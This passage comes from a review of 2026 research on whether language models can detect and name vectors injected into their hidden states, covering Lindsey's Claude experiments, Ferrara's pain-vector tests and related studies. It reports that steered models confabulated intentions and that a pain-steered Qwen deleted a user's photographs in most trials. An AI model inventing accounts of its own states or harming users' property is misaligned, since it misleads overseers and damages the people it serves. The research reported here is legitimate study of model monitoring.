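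The third target was a literary style that had no written instruction. The model described the framed vectors as "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which suited the style, but it also named a narrator who seems not to exist. This is early evidence, from three targets and one small model. The method also requires control over training, so it would not help an auditor who receives a finished prefix. A prefix computed from hidden states has no sentence frame unless its designers build one in.

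### Asking a model about an injected state

All these methods need access to the vectors. Asking the model whether something had altered its hidden states would be simpler. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this with several versions of Anthropic's Claude. To obtain a vector for a word, Lindsey saved the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

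A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the word, and then identified the word correctly. If it had mentioned the word first, it could have inferred the injection from its own reply. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. The vectors did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

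The failed trials show that a vector can affect a reply without the model reporting the injection. After an injection of "ocean", the model said it detected nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections often made it write about the concept without recognising anything unusual. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could check only whether the model detected the injection and named the right word, and the model may have invented the rest of its account.

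In another experiment, Lindsey injected the vector for a word such as "bread" at the token positions of an unrelated sentence. On separate runs, Lindsey asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the models did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. An injected vector therefore need not erase the text at the same positions, and the question can determine whether the answer reflects the vector or the text.

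An injected vector can also change how a model explains text that stays the same. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the conversation before the word appeared, Claude more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect. Claude apparently judged what it had intended partly from its earlier hidden states, which Lindsey had altered.

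In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a similar gap in large open models, which could detect an injected vector without reliably identifying its content. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A model may therefore be right that a vector was injected but wrong about its content, which matters to anyone using such reports as evidence.

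The prompt also has a large effect on whether a model reports an injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model replied that nothing had happened, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. After the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Training can raise detection further. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which LoRA training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, and correct naming of concepts that were not in the training data to 71.2%.

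### When the answer follows the text

An injected vector can also have almost no effect on the answer. The image system Frozen, for example, answered questions about pictures mostly by guessing from the question. This shows that it relied on the text and on patterns learned in training, but because the pictures did not contradict the questions, it doesn't show which source the model would follow in a conflict.

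Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, separated the effect of a vector added to the hidden states from the effect of the text. Ferrara tested a direction that earlier researchers had associated with pain, directions for sadness and fear, and several random ones, adding each to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while the model processed a neutral task and generated an answer. The model then answered a question about whether anything had changed, with the options pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, and nothing. For comparison, it answered the same question about the same written conversation with the vector removed.

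The two smaller models, including a version of Qwen trained not to deny having feelings, named pain in 4 of 4,320 trials with the pain vector. Qwen2.5-32B, with and without such training, never named it in 2,880 trials. Across all the injected directions, the smaller models chose the same category with and without the vector in 98.7% to 100% of trials. In most of these answers, they reported that nothing had changed or, in the version trained not to deny feelings, a push without emotion. The vector therefore rarely changed the models' answers, but the text did not clearly contradict it.

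The information was still in the hidden states. Just before the model answered, linear probes distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when only the altered text was available. The pain vector also changed what the models did. In one test, Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a button that deleted a user's photographs and one that switched on a lamp. It chose to delete the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector and in 16% to 29% with the sadness vector.

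The label "pain" cannot explain most of the result, because the models could have reported sadness or some other change and almost never did. Still, they may have had no reason to call this state "pain". When Llama completed sentences beginning "I feel", the vector produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and never a word for physical pain. Unmodified models that read the altered answers often chose "sadness".

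Ferrara also kept the vector active while the model answered the question. At about the strength that earlier researchers had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8%. As a control, Llama judged a neutral passage by someone else under the same injection, and it named pain in 38.3% of trials. The vector was affecting Llama's judgements about emotion in general, and Llama was not reporting its own state.

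These results conflict with Lindsey's less than they seem to. Even the best Claude models in Lindsey's tests missed most injections, and Ferrara tested smaller models from other developers. The injected states also differed. In Lindsey's tests, Opus 4.1 was best at recognising abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In Ferrara's extended tests on Qwen, injecting joy, calm or topics such as the ocean slightly raised the probability of the matching label, but injecting pain did not. Neither study can show how a model would report a state that arose without an injection.

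In one of Ferrara's tests, the text mentioned pain, and the pain vector made the model less likely to report it. Qwen2.5-7B had pressed a button described as relieving its pain but disadvantaging the user. It named pain in 15.2% of these cases when it answered from the written conversation alone, but in only 5.8% with the pain vector restored. A report that mentions the injected concept may therefore come from the text rather than the vector.

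Training the models to report the vector removed most of these failures. Ferrara trained LoRA updates on conversations whose text was the same whichever vector was present, so the models could get the answer only from the hidden states. The trained models named the right state on every new task, apart from a few errors with random vectors in Qwen2.5-32B. But when Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B on six directions and tested it on five others, it named the new ones correctly at most 6% of the time. It always reported sadness as pain, the closest direction it had learned. A trained model may therefore follow the vector instead of the text and still give a new state the name of one it learned in training.
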